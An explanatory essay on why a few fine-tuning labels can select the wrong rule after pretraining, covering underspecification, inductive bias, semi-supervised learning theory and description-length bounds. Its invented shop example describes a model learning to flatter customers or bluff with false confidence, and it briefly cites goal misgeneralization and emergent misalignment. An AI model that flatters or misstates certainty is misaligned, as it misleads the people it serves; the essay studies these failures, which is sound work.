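# When a few labels are enough to specify a goal after pretraining, and when they select the wrong one

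## The problem: many rules fit the same few examples

Developers of AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually teach a model how to behave from a small set of examples, after a much longer stage of training that doesn't specify how it should behave. A small set of examples always fits many rules, so a model can reproduce every example and still have learned a rule its developers did not intend. Whether that happens depends on the examples and on what the model learned in the first stage.

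### Pretraining, fine-tuning and labels

*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training a large language model, which is a neural network. The network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Nobody needs to annotate the text, because it already contains the correct next token. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but isn't specialized for any particular task.

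*Fine-tuning* is later training of the same model on a smaller set of examples of wanted behaviour. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 to make the assistant InstructGPT. OpenAI employed about 40 labellers to write answers to prompts, and the model learned to produce those answers. The labellers also ranked answers against each other, and further training pushed the model towards the kind they ranked higher. A written answer is a *demonstration*, and a ranking expresses a *preference*. Both are *labels* in the broad sense of signals of what people want on one input. The class names used in older machine learning, such as "spam" and "not spam", are labels too.

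Fine-tuning uses far less computation and text than pretraining. Türkoğlu cites figures of 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation for pretraining GPT-3, 4.9 for learning from demonstrations and 60 for learning from rankings. For Olmo 3, a more recent open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of *midtraining* (a stage between the two, usually on chosen or synthetic documents) and 45 billion of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning text is less than a hundredth of the text the model had already seen, and it cannot cover every situation in which people will use the model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) starts from this difficulty. Developers cannot demonstrate every behaviour they want in every setting, and even in the settings they do cover, the demonstrations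 may leave open which motive the model should learn.

### Five replies and three rules

Take an invented case. An online shop wants a model to answer its customers, and it fine-tunes a base model on five replies by a good employee:

- A customer asks whether a parcel has left the warehouse. It left this morning, the employee writes, and will arrive on Thursday.
- A customer asks how long she has to return a lamp. She has thirty days, and the return is free.
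- A customer asks whether a kettle works with European sockets. It does.
- A customer asks whether the shop has paid his refund. It paid on Monday.
- A customer asks whether a jacket is in stock in medium. There are two left.

In all five cases, the employee knew the answer and it was good news, so at least three rules produce the same replies. One is "be truthful": say what the shop's records show, and admit when they don't settle the question. Another is "sound confident": give the most likely answer and never mention doubt. A third is "please the customer": give the answer the customer hopes to hear.

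Each of these is a *candidate rule*, a rule for behaving that fits all the labels so far. The *intended rule* is truthfulness, because that is what the shop's owners want. A *rival rule* is a candidate rule that differs from the intended one on other inputs, such as "sound confident" or "please the customer". Two further questions show how the rules differ.

| Situation | Be truthful | Sound confident | Please the customer |
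|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks whether a parcel will arrive by Saturday. Most parcels do arrive in time, but the courier has reported nothing for three days. | Nobody can tell yet. | Yes, it will. | Yes, it will. |
| A customer hopes that the warranty lasts three years. It lasts two. | It lasts two years. | It lasts two years. | It lasts three years. |

A *separating example* is an input on which the intended rule and a rival give different answers. On the parcel question, truthfulness gives a different answer from both "sound confident" and "please the customer", so a sixth label there would exclude both rivals. On the warranty question, only "please the customer" gives a different answer, so a sixth label there would exclude that rule but not "sound confident". A thousand more labels like the first five would exclude neither, because all three rules agree on those examples.

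Even the parcel question leaves other rival rules possible, such as "be truthful, except when a sale depends on it". No finite set of labels rules out every rival, but the model will still give some answer when a sale depends on it. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner end up with one rule rather than another when the labels fit both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) traces it to the combination of a network's architecture, training data, objective and learning procedure.

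A model's inductive bias can be measured. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave versions of GPT-3 prompts with sixteen labelled texts each. In one case, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so a rule about sentiment and a rule about topic fitted equally well. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 texts for which the two rules gave different labels, such as praise for a restaurant, and counted how often its answers matched each rule. With only two labels, each answer matched exactly one rule, so a share of 0.5 for each meant no bias. GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment. The labels cannot explain this preference because they fitted both rules, and the prompt did not change the model's weights, so the model had the preference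 before it saw the examples.

### Why a held-out test does not help

Developers usually check a model by setting some labelled examples aside before training and counting how many the trained model gets right. These held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they cannot show which rule the model learned. If the shop's files contain only well-informed replies with good news in them, all three rules score 100%.

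Suppose separating examples make up a small share ε of the files. On a large held-out set, the intended rule then scores 100% and the rival scores 100% minus ε. A set of n examples contains no separating example with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, five labeled examples include no separating example about 95% of the time, and a held-out set of 100 includes none about 37% of the time. If the larger set does include one, the rival's score drops by only about a point, which is easy to attribute to noise.

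D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. The intended rule then scores no better than its rivals, and which one training produces depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. When the researchers varied only such choices, models with equal held-out scores behaved differently on specially designed inputs in every application they tried, from medical imaging to language. They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which the wrong rule fits the training data better than the intended one. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, and ignoring the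 ink would have lowered its held-out score.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT a hundred times on the same labels, for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, all hundred copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model that only checks whether the two sentences share their words gets every such pair wrong. All the copies had the same pretraining and the same labels, so in this case chance partly determined which rule each copy learned.

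In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied a cleaner case, without pretraining. They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. One rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones; a stricter rule also requires the brackets to nest properly. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings, but on strings such as "())(", where the counts match but the nesting fails, they split into groups, some counting and some checking the nesting. A small group used only the first bracket on these strings, though not on familiar ones. That rule gives wrong answers on half of the strings the networks had learned to reject, so it was never a candidate. Even a careful list of candidate rules may therefore omit the one a model follows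 on new inputs.

Agents that learn from rewards have the same problem with goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known video game case in which an agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. The reward was correct, but the agent learned to go to the end of the level, which in training had nearly always meant collecting the coin. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), such failures tend to arise when several possible reward functions produce similar behaviour on the training set and different behaviour elsewhere.

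### Pretraining as semi-supervised learning

Semi-supervised learning is an older branch of machine learning that deals with the same shortage of labels. The learner has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones: ten thousand photographs of animals, say, of which twenty carry a name. In the standard form, which *Unlabeled Data vs. Pre-trained Knowledge* (2025) sets out, training minimises a sum of two terms:

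total loss = loss on the labelled examples + λ × loss on the unlabelled examples

The number λ sets the weight of the unlabelled part, which can, for instance, penalise a learner for classifying two nearly identical photographs differently. This part helps only if the data have the right structure. The best-known description of that structure is the *cluster assumption*, that inputs in the same dense group have labels that are the same or vary smoothly.

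Pretraining followed by fine-tuning optimizes the two parts of this sum one after the other. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues call unsupervised pretraining "a special case of semi-supervised learning" in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper behind OpenAI's first GPT model. It uses unlabelled data to find a good starting point for the weights, whereas other methods use the data to add a term to the loss. The researchers pretrained a network on more than 7,000 unpublished books, fine-tuned it for each of twelve language tasks, and beat the best earlier results on nine. The approach also works for images. In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020), a network that learned first from unlabelled images and then from a tenth of the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, reached 77.5% accuracy, which was better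 than standard training on all the labels.

So the pretraining data serve as the unlabelled examples, and the demonstrations serve as the labels. In the shop's case, the base model was trained on text by careful people, bluffers and flatterers. If their writing differs enough for the model to have learned distinct patterns, the five replies only have to pick out truthfulness, not teach it from scratch.

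The correspondence is loose, though, because semi-supervised learning theory mostly assumes that the labelled examples, the unlabelled examples and the later inputs all come from one source. Radford and colleagues already didn't require their books and their tasks to share a source, and when developers make an assistant, they choose the prompts for fine-tuning, while users later type whatever they like. As a consequence, Türkoğlu reports, a GPT-3 fine-tuned on public instruction datasets did worse on prompts from OpenAI's users than one fine-tuned on answers from OpenAI's labellers, though the quality of the answers may explain part of that gap.

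Demonstrations also differ from image labels, which assign each photograph to one of a fixed number of classes. A demonstration shows one of very many acceptable replies, and developers want the model to learn a way of behaving that carries over to requests unlike any they have shown. The groups that matter are therefore groups of behaviours or speakers, which may cut across the topics of the text. Labels on one narrow kind of request can also change behaviour on all the others, as in *emergent misalignment*, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

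Finally, in the textbook picture the unlabelled data fix the groups and the labels only name them, but fine-tuning changes the weights and can change the groups themselves. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examines how far this happens in six open base models and their fine-tuned versions. It compares the models' answers with the results of linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input and are used to find out what the network represents. Probes separated German texts written by people from those written by AI well, but the models' answers did not, and fine-tuning made the answers worse on average. On whether negated statements were true, fine-tuning corrected answers that several base models had got wrong, although probes could already decode the truth almost perfectly. Fine-tuning mostly changed how the models turned their representations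 into answers, but in several cases it changed the representations too.

Another of Laubrock's experiments resembles the shop's problem. He added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data, and the model got better at judging authorship in newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages its judgments reversed, and human messages tended to get the more AI-like ratings. Its answers on chat also followed a probe that he had fitted to the base model on news alone. The labels probably picked out a property that the base model already represented, and that goes with AI authorship in news but with human authorship in chat.

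A few labels can select the intended rule only if the model learned something close enough to it during pretraining for the labels to identify it. If the model also learned other rules that fit the labels, as the shop's model surely did, its inductive bias must favour the intended rule on inputs where the labels don't determine the answer.

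## The cluster assumption: what unlabelled data can and cannot save

In the earlier example, twenty of the ten thousand animal photographs are labelled. If the photographs fall into a few clear groups, each containing one kind of animal, twenty labels may be enough to name the animal in every photograph. But if the groups follow the background, so that everything photographed on grass ends up together, extending the labels to whole groups gives thousands of photographs the wrong name. Semi-supervised learning theory covers how many labels such groups can save and what must be true of the groups for that to happen.

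### Dense groups, thin gaps and curved surfaces

An input x has density p(x), which is high where inputs are common. Each label is 0 or 1, and η(x) is the probability that x has label 1. The best possible rule answers 1 wherever η(x) is at least ½. A learner is any procedure that turns data into a rule, which should be as close to the best rule as possible.

Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, starts from Seeger's informal idea that two inputs should have the same label if some path between them passes only through regions where inputs are common. This leaves "common" undefined, and labels that are partly random won't always agree even within a group. Rigollet makes the idea exact by keeping only the inputs with p(x) ≥ λ, for a chosen density level λ. These inputs fall into separate connected pieces, called clusters.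 The *cluster assumption* is that the best answer never changes within a cluster, so η(x) stays on one side of ½. The labels of any two inputs in the same cluster then agree at least as often as they disagree. The user has to choose λ, and a lower λ puts more inputs into clusters, which makes the assumption stronger.

*Low-density separation* is the assumption that the boundary between the labels runs through a region where inputs are rare. It is closely related to the cluster assumption, since a boundary that cannot cross a cluster has to run outside all of them, but it suggests a different method, putting the boundary where the data are thinnest. In their survey of the theory, *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, Mey and Loog (2019) treat it as a special case of the cluster assumption and know of no work that proves guarantees for it directly.

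Mey and Loog distinguish two meanings of the *manifold assumption*. The first is only that inputs lie near some curve or surface within the space of possible inputs. For example, if a camera circles a statue and takes million-pixel photographs, the photographs all lie on one closed curve in the million-dimensional space of possible pictures. The second adds that inputs that are close *along* the surface have similar labels, which is essentially the cluster assumption with a different measure of distance. The difference matters because the first meaning does not involve labels. Lafferty and Wasserman showed for one kind of prediction problem that knowing the surface alone does not improve the rate at which error falls as labels accumulate, because an ordinary learner can adapt to the surface anyway.

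### Why the inputs must be linked to the labels

Seeger also gave a short argument for why some link between inputs and labels is necessary. Suppose one unknown quantity, μ, determines which inputs occur, and another, θ, determines how inputs get their labels, and the two are independent. After n labelled examples, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × P(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

Unlabelled inputs depend only on μ, so they would contribute a factor that does not contain θ and therefore cancels. Adding a billion unlabelled photographs to the twenty labels would not change the probabilities for θ.

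*Semi-supervised* methods can gain a lot from unlabelled inputs if μ and θ have something in common. Suppose, for example, that each of two classes of inputs follows its own bell curve. The centres and widths of the curves determine both where inputs are common and where the best boundary lies, so every unlabelled input carries some information about the boundary. *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) finds conditions on models with continuous parameters under which unlabelled examples are as useful as labelled ones for the rate at which the error falls. With n labelled examples and about as many unlabelled ones, the error falls like 1/n; if the number of unlabelled examples grows like n^1.5, it falls like 1/n^1.5.

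Whether such a link exists may depend on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues compared the two cases in an analysis that Mey and Loog summarise. A patient's risk factors cause an illness, and a doctor can't learn which ones are dangerous from how common each one is. An illness causes symptoms, so patients with the same illness tend to resemble each other, and unlabelled patient records can reveal the groups. Text is probably like the symptoms, at least for the online shop's purposes, because a writer's honesty or wish to please affects what he writes.

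Unlabelled data are still of some use under independence. A rule's error is an average over inputs, and unlabelled data show which inputs are common enough to matter. But the saving in labels from this alone is small, as the results of Ben-David and colleagues below show.

### What labels cost once the groups are known

Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, studied the most favourable case, where each of two classes has its own distribution of inputs and the unlabelled data are a mixture of the two. They assumed that this mixture can be separated into its two distributions in only one way, and that the learner has infinitely many unlabelled examples. The learner can then work out both distributions without labels, and needs labels only to tell which distribution belongs to which class. Its error falls exponentially towards the lowest possible error as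 the number of labels grows.

A small calculation shows how fast this is. Suppose the unlabelled data form two groups that are known to have opposite labels, and each label the learner receives is wrong 10% of the time. There are then only two ways to assign labels to the groups, and each label received supports one of them, whichever group it comes from. The learner chooses the assignment that most labels support.

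| Labels | The majority is wrong if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the label is wrong | 10% |
| 3 | at least two are wrong: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ | 2.8% |
| 5 | at least three are wrong: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ | 0.9% |

Castelli and Cover's general formula, as Mey and Loog give it, bounds the learner's excess error (its error above the lowest possible) by roughly

( 2√(q(1 − q)) × ∫ √(f₁(x) f₂(x)) dx )ⁿ

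Here q is the share of inputs in one class, and f₁ and f₂ are the densities of the two classes. The integral measures how much the classes overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. In the example, with groups of equal size, the whole bracket is 0.6, so each additional label multiplies the bound by 0.6. An ordinary learner's error typically falls as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels.

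In the 0.9% of cases where the learner fails, however, it swaps the two names and gets every input wrong. The calculation also assumes that errors in the labels are independent. Five labels that share one mistake, as they might if they all came from the same weak labeller, give no more information than one.

Rigollet dropped the assumption that the groups have opposite labels and took a separate majority vote in each. If the clusters are known, the expected excess error inside them is at most

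2 × Σⱼ δⱼ exp(−n δⱼ² / 2)

where δⱼ is cluster j's share of the inputs, multiplied by how one-sided its labels are (0.8 if 10% are wrong). For two equal groups, δⱼ is 0.4 and the bound is 1.6 × e^(−0.08n). This is still exponential, but it guarantees nothing at five labels and gives about 3% at fifty. Much of that is slack in the bound. Some of it is real, because five random labels all land in the same group about 6% of the time, and then the other group has no label at all. With twenty groups, five labels leave at least fifteen of them without one.

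### When unlabelled data can find the groups

So far we have assumed that the groups are known exactly. In practice, a learner has to find them from a finite set of unlabelled examples. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, worked out when that is possible.

Inputs are points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. They come from several sources, each covering a connected region with sharp edges. The learner must predict a number, such as a price, that varies smoothly within each source but can jump between sources. Regions may overlap. Cutting the cube along the edges of all the regions gives the *decision sets*. Two separate regions give two decision sets, and two overlapping regions give three: the overlap and the part of each region outside it. The target varies smoothly within each decision set.

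The *margin* γ measures how hard the sets are to tell apart. If the regions do not overlap, γ is positive and equals the width of the narrowest gap between them or of the narrowest region, whichever is smaller. If any regions overlap, γ is negative and its magnitude is the width of the narrowest decision set.

Singh and colleagues compare three learners, all with n labels. A "clairvoyant" learner is given the decision sets in advance and fits each one separately. An ordinary learner has only the labels. A semi-supervised learner also has m unlabelled inputs, which it uses to estimate the decision sets. It puts two inputs in the same set if a chain of unlabelled points connects them, with each point close to the next and similar in density. The density condition is needed where inputs from two sources overlap, which makes the density jump.

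The typical spacing among n random points in the cube is about n^(−1/d). Up to constants and logarithms, the chains give the right sets when the size of the margin exceeds the spacing of the unlabelled points, m^(−1/d). The semi-supervised learner then does almost as well as the clairvoyant one. Its extra error is of order n × m^(−1/d), because the chains are unreliable in a thin strip along each boundary and any of the n labelled points may fall there.

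Their main result is a table of margin ranges. The version below adds an example with ten labels and a million unlabelled inputs in a square (d = 2), where the labelled points are about 0.3 apart and the unlabelled ones about 0.001. "Fast" means an error of order n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where α measures how smooth the target is, and "slow" means an error of order n^(−1/d).

| Margin | Example | Error with unlabelled data | Lowest guaranteed error without | Do they help? |
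|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, above a fixed width | 0.5 | fast | fast | No |
| Positive, above the spacing of the labelled points | 0.4 | fast | fast | No |
| Positive, between the two spacings | 0.05 | fast | slow | Yes |
| Positive or negative, smaller than the spacing of the unlabelled points | 0.0005 or −0.0005 | slow | slow | No |
| Negative, larger in size than the spacing of the unlabelled points | −0.05 | fast | slow | Yes |
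| Negative, larger in size than a fixed width | −0.5 | fast | slow | Yes |

If the gap between groups is wider than the spacing between labelled points, the labelled points already show where the groups are, and more unlabelled inputs add nothing. This is true even when the gap is narrow in absolute terms. A gap of fixed width always becomes wider than the spacing eventually, because labelled points get closer together as their number grows.

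Ten labelled points are too few to reveal a gap of 0.05 between the two groups. A supervised learner, which uses only labelled points, blurs the groups together near the boundary, and its error falls slowly as labels are added. The unlabelled points are dense enough to reveal the gap, so they help a semi-supervised learner. If the gap shrinks to 0.0005, the unlabelled points are too sparse to reveal it. The semi-supervised learner then loses its advantage, but it does no worse, up to logarithmic factors, than the best guarantee for a supervised learner.

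By contrast, unlabelled data continue to help with an overlap, however wide the overlap gets. No inputs fall inside a gap, so a learner can put its boundary anywhere in the gap without making a mistake. But the edge of an overlap has inputs on both sides, so misplacing it causes mistakes. Unlabelled points locate that edge much more precisely than labelled points do because there are more of them.

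With d = 2 and α = 2, the fast error is n^(−2/3) and the slow error is n^(−1/2). Leaving out constants again, an error of 0.01 takes 1,000 labels at the fast rate and 10,000 at the slow one. In two-class classification the gap can be far larger, with the fast error falling exponentially and the slow error falling as n^(−1/d).

The table assumes that m is much greater than n^(2d), which means more than a trillion unlabelled inputs for 1,000 labels in two dimensions, and more than 10²⁰ for ten labels in ten dimensions. The exponential saving requires m to grow exponentially with n. Photographs and texts have far more than ten raw coordinates, so a method like this would need a much shorter description of them before it could find any groups.

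### How many labels a finite set of rules needs

Another way to see what groups are worth is to count the rules they leave. Let H be a finite set of rules that contains the right one, let |H| be their number, and suppose that the labels contain no mistakes. A rule that is wrong on a share ε or more of inputs fits n random labelled examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H| × e^(−εn). This is no greater than δ if

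n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many labels, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule that fits them all is wrong on less than a fraction ε of inputs.

Suppose the unlabelled data form twenty groups, and each group can have label 0 or 1. There are then 2²⁰ possible rules, or about a million. For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.05, which rounds up to 338 labels. With three groups, there are only eight rules, and the formula gives 102 labels. Going from about a million rules to eight reduces the number of labels by only about two thirds, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules.

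The bigger saving comes from how far apart the rules are, because grouping the inputs removes every rule that is only slightly different from the right one. With three groups of equal size, any two of the eight rules disagree on at least a third of the inputs, so a wrong rule is wrong at least that often. Setting ε to 1/3 instead of 5% gives 16 labels, which are enough to leave only the right rule with probability at least 95%.

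All of this depends on the right rule being among the eight. If the photographs group by background, no combination of group labels sorts the animals correctly, and more labels only help the learner find the combination with the fewest errors.

The bound also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the labelled ones. On questions like the shop's first five, "please the customer" always gives the right answer, so the bound doesn't rule it out. The formula doesn't determine which of the surviving rules a neural network learns, because that depends on the network's inductive bias.

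### Small savings, and some losses

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They asked how many labels a semi-supervised learner could save in the worst case if it knew the distribution of inputs perfectly but could assume nothing about how that distribution relates to the labels. No finite amount of unlabelled data could provide such perfect knowledge.

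The simplest rules Ben-David and colleagues consider are thresholds on a line, where every input up to some point t has label 1 and every input beyond it has label 0. An ordinary learner can put its cut at the highest input with label 1. For error ε and failure probability δ, this takes at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels. A learner given the distribution can instead put the cut between the highest input with label 1 and the lowest with label 0, so that half of the inputs in between lie on each side. This takes at most (ln(1/δ) + ln 2)/(2ε) labels. For ε = δ = 0.05, the first method takes at most 60 labels and the second at most 37. They also proved that, for very small ε, even a learner given the whole distribution needs at least about half the ordinary number of labels.

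Even a distribution with two clear clumps does no better than this, and their proof explains why. Stretching the line where inputs are crowded and squeezing it where they are rare turns any smooth distribution into a uniform one, and a threshold is still a threshold afterwards. The clumps disappear, but the learning problem is exactly as hard as before. Knowing where the clumps are therefore doesn't help locate the threshold unless we assume that it lies between them.

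The three researchers conjectured more generally that, for any set of rules, knowing the distribution saves at most a constant factor that depends only on the set. Mey and Loog review later work on this conjecture. Darnstädt and colleagues proved a slightly weaker version for labels without mistakes. If H is finite, the saving is at most a factor of order ln|H|, provided the ordinary learner is allowed twice the error. A similar limit holds for infinite sets of rules with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The conjecture is false for some sets with infinite VC dimension. Mey and Loog still listed it as open in 2020 for noisy labels and finite VC dimension.

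Clusters can also be misleading when each label has its own single-peaked group. Ben-David and colleagues built several such examples in which a cut at the point of lowest density does worse than ordinary learning from enough labels. In one, half of the inputs have label 0 and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the other half have label 1 and follow a bell curve with mean 4 and standard deviation 2.

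The best cut between the two groups is at about 1.66, where the curves cross. It misclassifies 4.8% of the inputs with label 0 and 12.1% of those with label 1, or 8.5% overall. The density of all inputs together is lowest at about 2.36, because the narrow curve falls off much faster than the wide one. A cut there misclassifies only 0.9% of the inputs with label 0 but 20.6% of those with label 1, or about 11% overall. More unlabelled data would only bring the learner's cut closer to 2.36, whereas an ordinary learner that minimises its errors on labelled examples would approach 1.66.

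In this example, Rigollet's exact version of the cluster assumption narrowly fails. The density at 1.66 is slightly higher than at the peak of the right-hand group, so any level λ low enough to include that group also extends the left-hand cluster past 1.66, into inputs whose best label is 1. Someone who saw only the unlabelled data would still find two clean groups and no sign that the assumption fails. In another example, both curves have standard deviation 1 and their means are 2 apart. The combined density then has a single peak, and the best cut runs through it.

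### How the results fit together

Castelli and Cover's result on savings and Ben-David and colleagues' result on limits are both correct, because they make different assumptions about which labellings are possible. Ben-David and colleagues consider the worst labelling that the set of rules allows. The cluster assumption excludes most labellings before any label is seen, including the ones that make the worst case so bad.

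Even with the cluster assumption, exponential savings require one label to be clearly more common than the other within each group. In the calculation above, labels were wrong 10% of the time and a majority of five was wrong 0.9% of the time. If labels are wrong 45% of the time, a majority of five is still wrong 41% of the time. However many labels there are, a noise level close enough to 50% makes their majority unreliable, so a guarantee that has to hold for every noise level improves only at the usual 1/√n rate. Mey and Loog point out that this is why Rigollet's exponential bound doesn't hold uniformly over all distributions.

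Rigollet proved a limit that applies even when the clusters are perfect. Some inputs usually lie outside every cluster, where the cluster assumption doesn't apply and unlabelled data cannot improve the learning rate. If 10% of inputs lie outside, the error on that 10% falls at the ordinary slow rate, and after enough labels it makes up nearly all of the total error. Rigollet therefore measures the benefit only inside the clusters. He suggests that when labels are scarce, it may be more reasonable not to classify inputs outside them.

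Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, found that most of the positive results depend on one of three favourable set-ups. Castelli and Cover, among others, give the learner the exact distribution of inputs. Singh and colleagues, in two of the cases where unlabelled data help, let the set of problems change with the number of examples, so that the margin is always too small to detect from the labelled points but large enough to detect from the unlabelled ones. In their last case, the overlap has a fixed minimum width, which makes the groups easy to find. If the gap is fixed, the ordinary learner eventually catches up, which is why work by Rigollet and others had seemed to conflict with the more hopeful results. Singh and colleagues argue that learning rates are the wrong measure when labels are few, because knowing that ten thousand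 labels would have been enough doesn't help a learner that has ten.

Knowing the exact input distribution can make an impossible learning problem possible. In an example by Niyogi, the inputs lie on a closed curve of unknown shape, with one half labelled 1 and the other 0. A learner that is given the curve only needs to find the two points where the label changes. Without the curve, no fixed number of labels is enough, because the curve may be arbitrarily tangled. Göpfert and colleagues proved that unlabelled examples can't make an impossible problem possible if their number is finite and depends only on the number of labels. Suppose n labelled and u unlabelled examples were enough for every problem in a given set. A learner that uses only labelled data could then collect n + u labelled examples, ignore u of the labels and do equally well, so the problems were already learnable from labelled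 data alone.

They also found cases in which a finite supply of unlabelled data improves the rate. Their simplest example has only two possible inputs, described as two coins. Each coin's probability of landing heads equals its share of the data, so if one coin makes up 60% of the data, it lands heads 60% of the time and the other lands heads 40% of the time. A learner can ignore the labels, count which coin appears more often and predict heads for it. With n labels and u unlabelled examples, its excess error is at most of order 1/√(n + u), compared with 1/√n for the best ordinary learner, so n² unlabelled examples reduce it to order 1/n.

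The exact match between the two percentages is essential. Suppose instead that the more common coin still favours heads, but its bias can be any size. It might appear 50.1% of the time and land heads 90% of the time. However many unlabelled examples there are, some problem in the set has frequencies too close to 50% to tell the coins apart, and a wrong guess now causes a large error. In the worst case, unlabelled data no longer improve the rate, even though they determine the right answer in principle.

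Göpfert and colleagues count only improvements in the rate, but a "constant factor" can greatly reduce the number of labels needed in practice. Mey and Loog give an example in which two classes lie on two spheres, one inside the other, in d dimensions. A learner that has found the spheres from unlabelled data needs only one label for each, while an ordinary learner needs a number of labels that grows with d. The reduction is a constant factor for any given d, but that factor grows without limit as d increases.

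None of these results provides a way to check the cluster assumption with only a few labels. The assumption concerns inputs and labels together, so testing it takes labels, and Mey and Loog conjecture that a test would probably need as many as learning the rule from labelled data alone. Azizyan and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their learner has a setting that controls how strongly it relies on dense regions, with zero giving an ordinary learner, and they choose the setting by its performance on held-out labels. If the assumption is false, this adds an error of order ln(n)/n for n labels, which is small when n is large but can be considerable when n is five. Like any held-out test, it also misses failures that occur only on kinds of input missing from the held-out data, such as the shop's warranty question.

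## How pretraining decides between rules that fit the labels

The results on clusters assume that the unlabelled data divide inputs into groups. In the online shop's case, the inputs are customers' questions, and grouping them cannot separate "be truthful", "sound confident" and "please the customer", because each rule gives an answer to every question. Comparing whole rules by how easily a pretrained model can express each one is more useful here.

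### Rules that are short to describe need fewer labels

*Alignment By Default* (John Wentworth, 2020) is an essay about whether a model trained only to predict might learn a simple representation of what people value, so that rough labels would be enough to identify it. In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy restated its central step as a general claim about learning. She described a learner that has to predict a long sequence of observations and occasionally receives a label. If the rule behind the labels takes a long description from scratch, learning it from labels alone takes many labels. But the learner also has a model of whatever produces the observations, and if the rule has a short description *in terms of that model*, far fewer labels may be enough. Kosoy did not prove the claim, but she was confident that someone could make it rigorous.

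A simple version follows from the earlier count of labels for a finite set of rules. Write each rule as a string of bits, using a code in which no rule's string is the beginning of another's, and let L be the length of the string. The earlier calculation gave every rule an equal share of the failure probability δ. This time, a rule of length L gets the share δ × 2^(−L). In a code of this kind the shares add up to at most δ, and the rest of the calculation goes through as before. If the labels contain no mistakes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule of at most L bits that fits them all is wrong on less than a fraction ε of inputs, provided that

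n ≥ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose that "be truthful" takes 500 bits to state in terms of letters and words but only 12 bits in terms of what the shop's base model has learned. (Both numbers are invented.) For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 6,992 labels in the first case and 227 in the second.

If a model already represents a property such as "the writer says only what the evidence supports", the labels only have to identify that property. If it were one of about four thousand that a learner could pick out equally easily, 12 bits would be enough to specify the rule, since 12 bits can pick one item from a list of 4,096.

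Kosoy adds that pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed, but never to zero, because something still has to connect the labels to what people want. Kosoy also says that pretraining does little to exclude rules that fit everything seen so far but later fail badly.

### Why the shorter of two rules wins a tie

Like the earlier formula, this one does not rule out "sound confident". Suppose, for comparison with "be truthful", that this rule takes 8 bits. It might well be shorter, since confident writing is more common in the pretraining data than careful admissions of doubt.

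A Bayesian learner that prefers short rules can start by giving each rule a probability proportional to 2^(−L). "Be truthful" gets 2^(−12) and "sound confident" gets 2^(−8), so the rival starts ahead by 2⁴ to 1, or 16 to 1. Each label then multiplies the odds by

(probability of the label if the intended rule is right) / (probability of the label if the rival is right)

If both rules give the same answer, this ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 16 to 1 no matter how many such labels there are.

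Suppose that 5% of labels are wrong and that a separating example has two possible answers. A label that agrees with "be truthful" has a probability of 0.95 under that rule and 0.05 under "sound confident", which gives a likelihood ratio of 19 in favor of "be truthful".

| Labels | Odds, intended rule to rival | Probability of the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any number that both rules fit | 1 to 16 | 6% |
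| One separating label | 19 to 16 | 54% |
| Two separating labels | 361 to 16, or about 23 to 1 | 96% |
| Three separating labels | 6,859 to 16, or about 429 to 1 | 99.8% |

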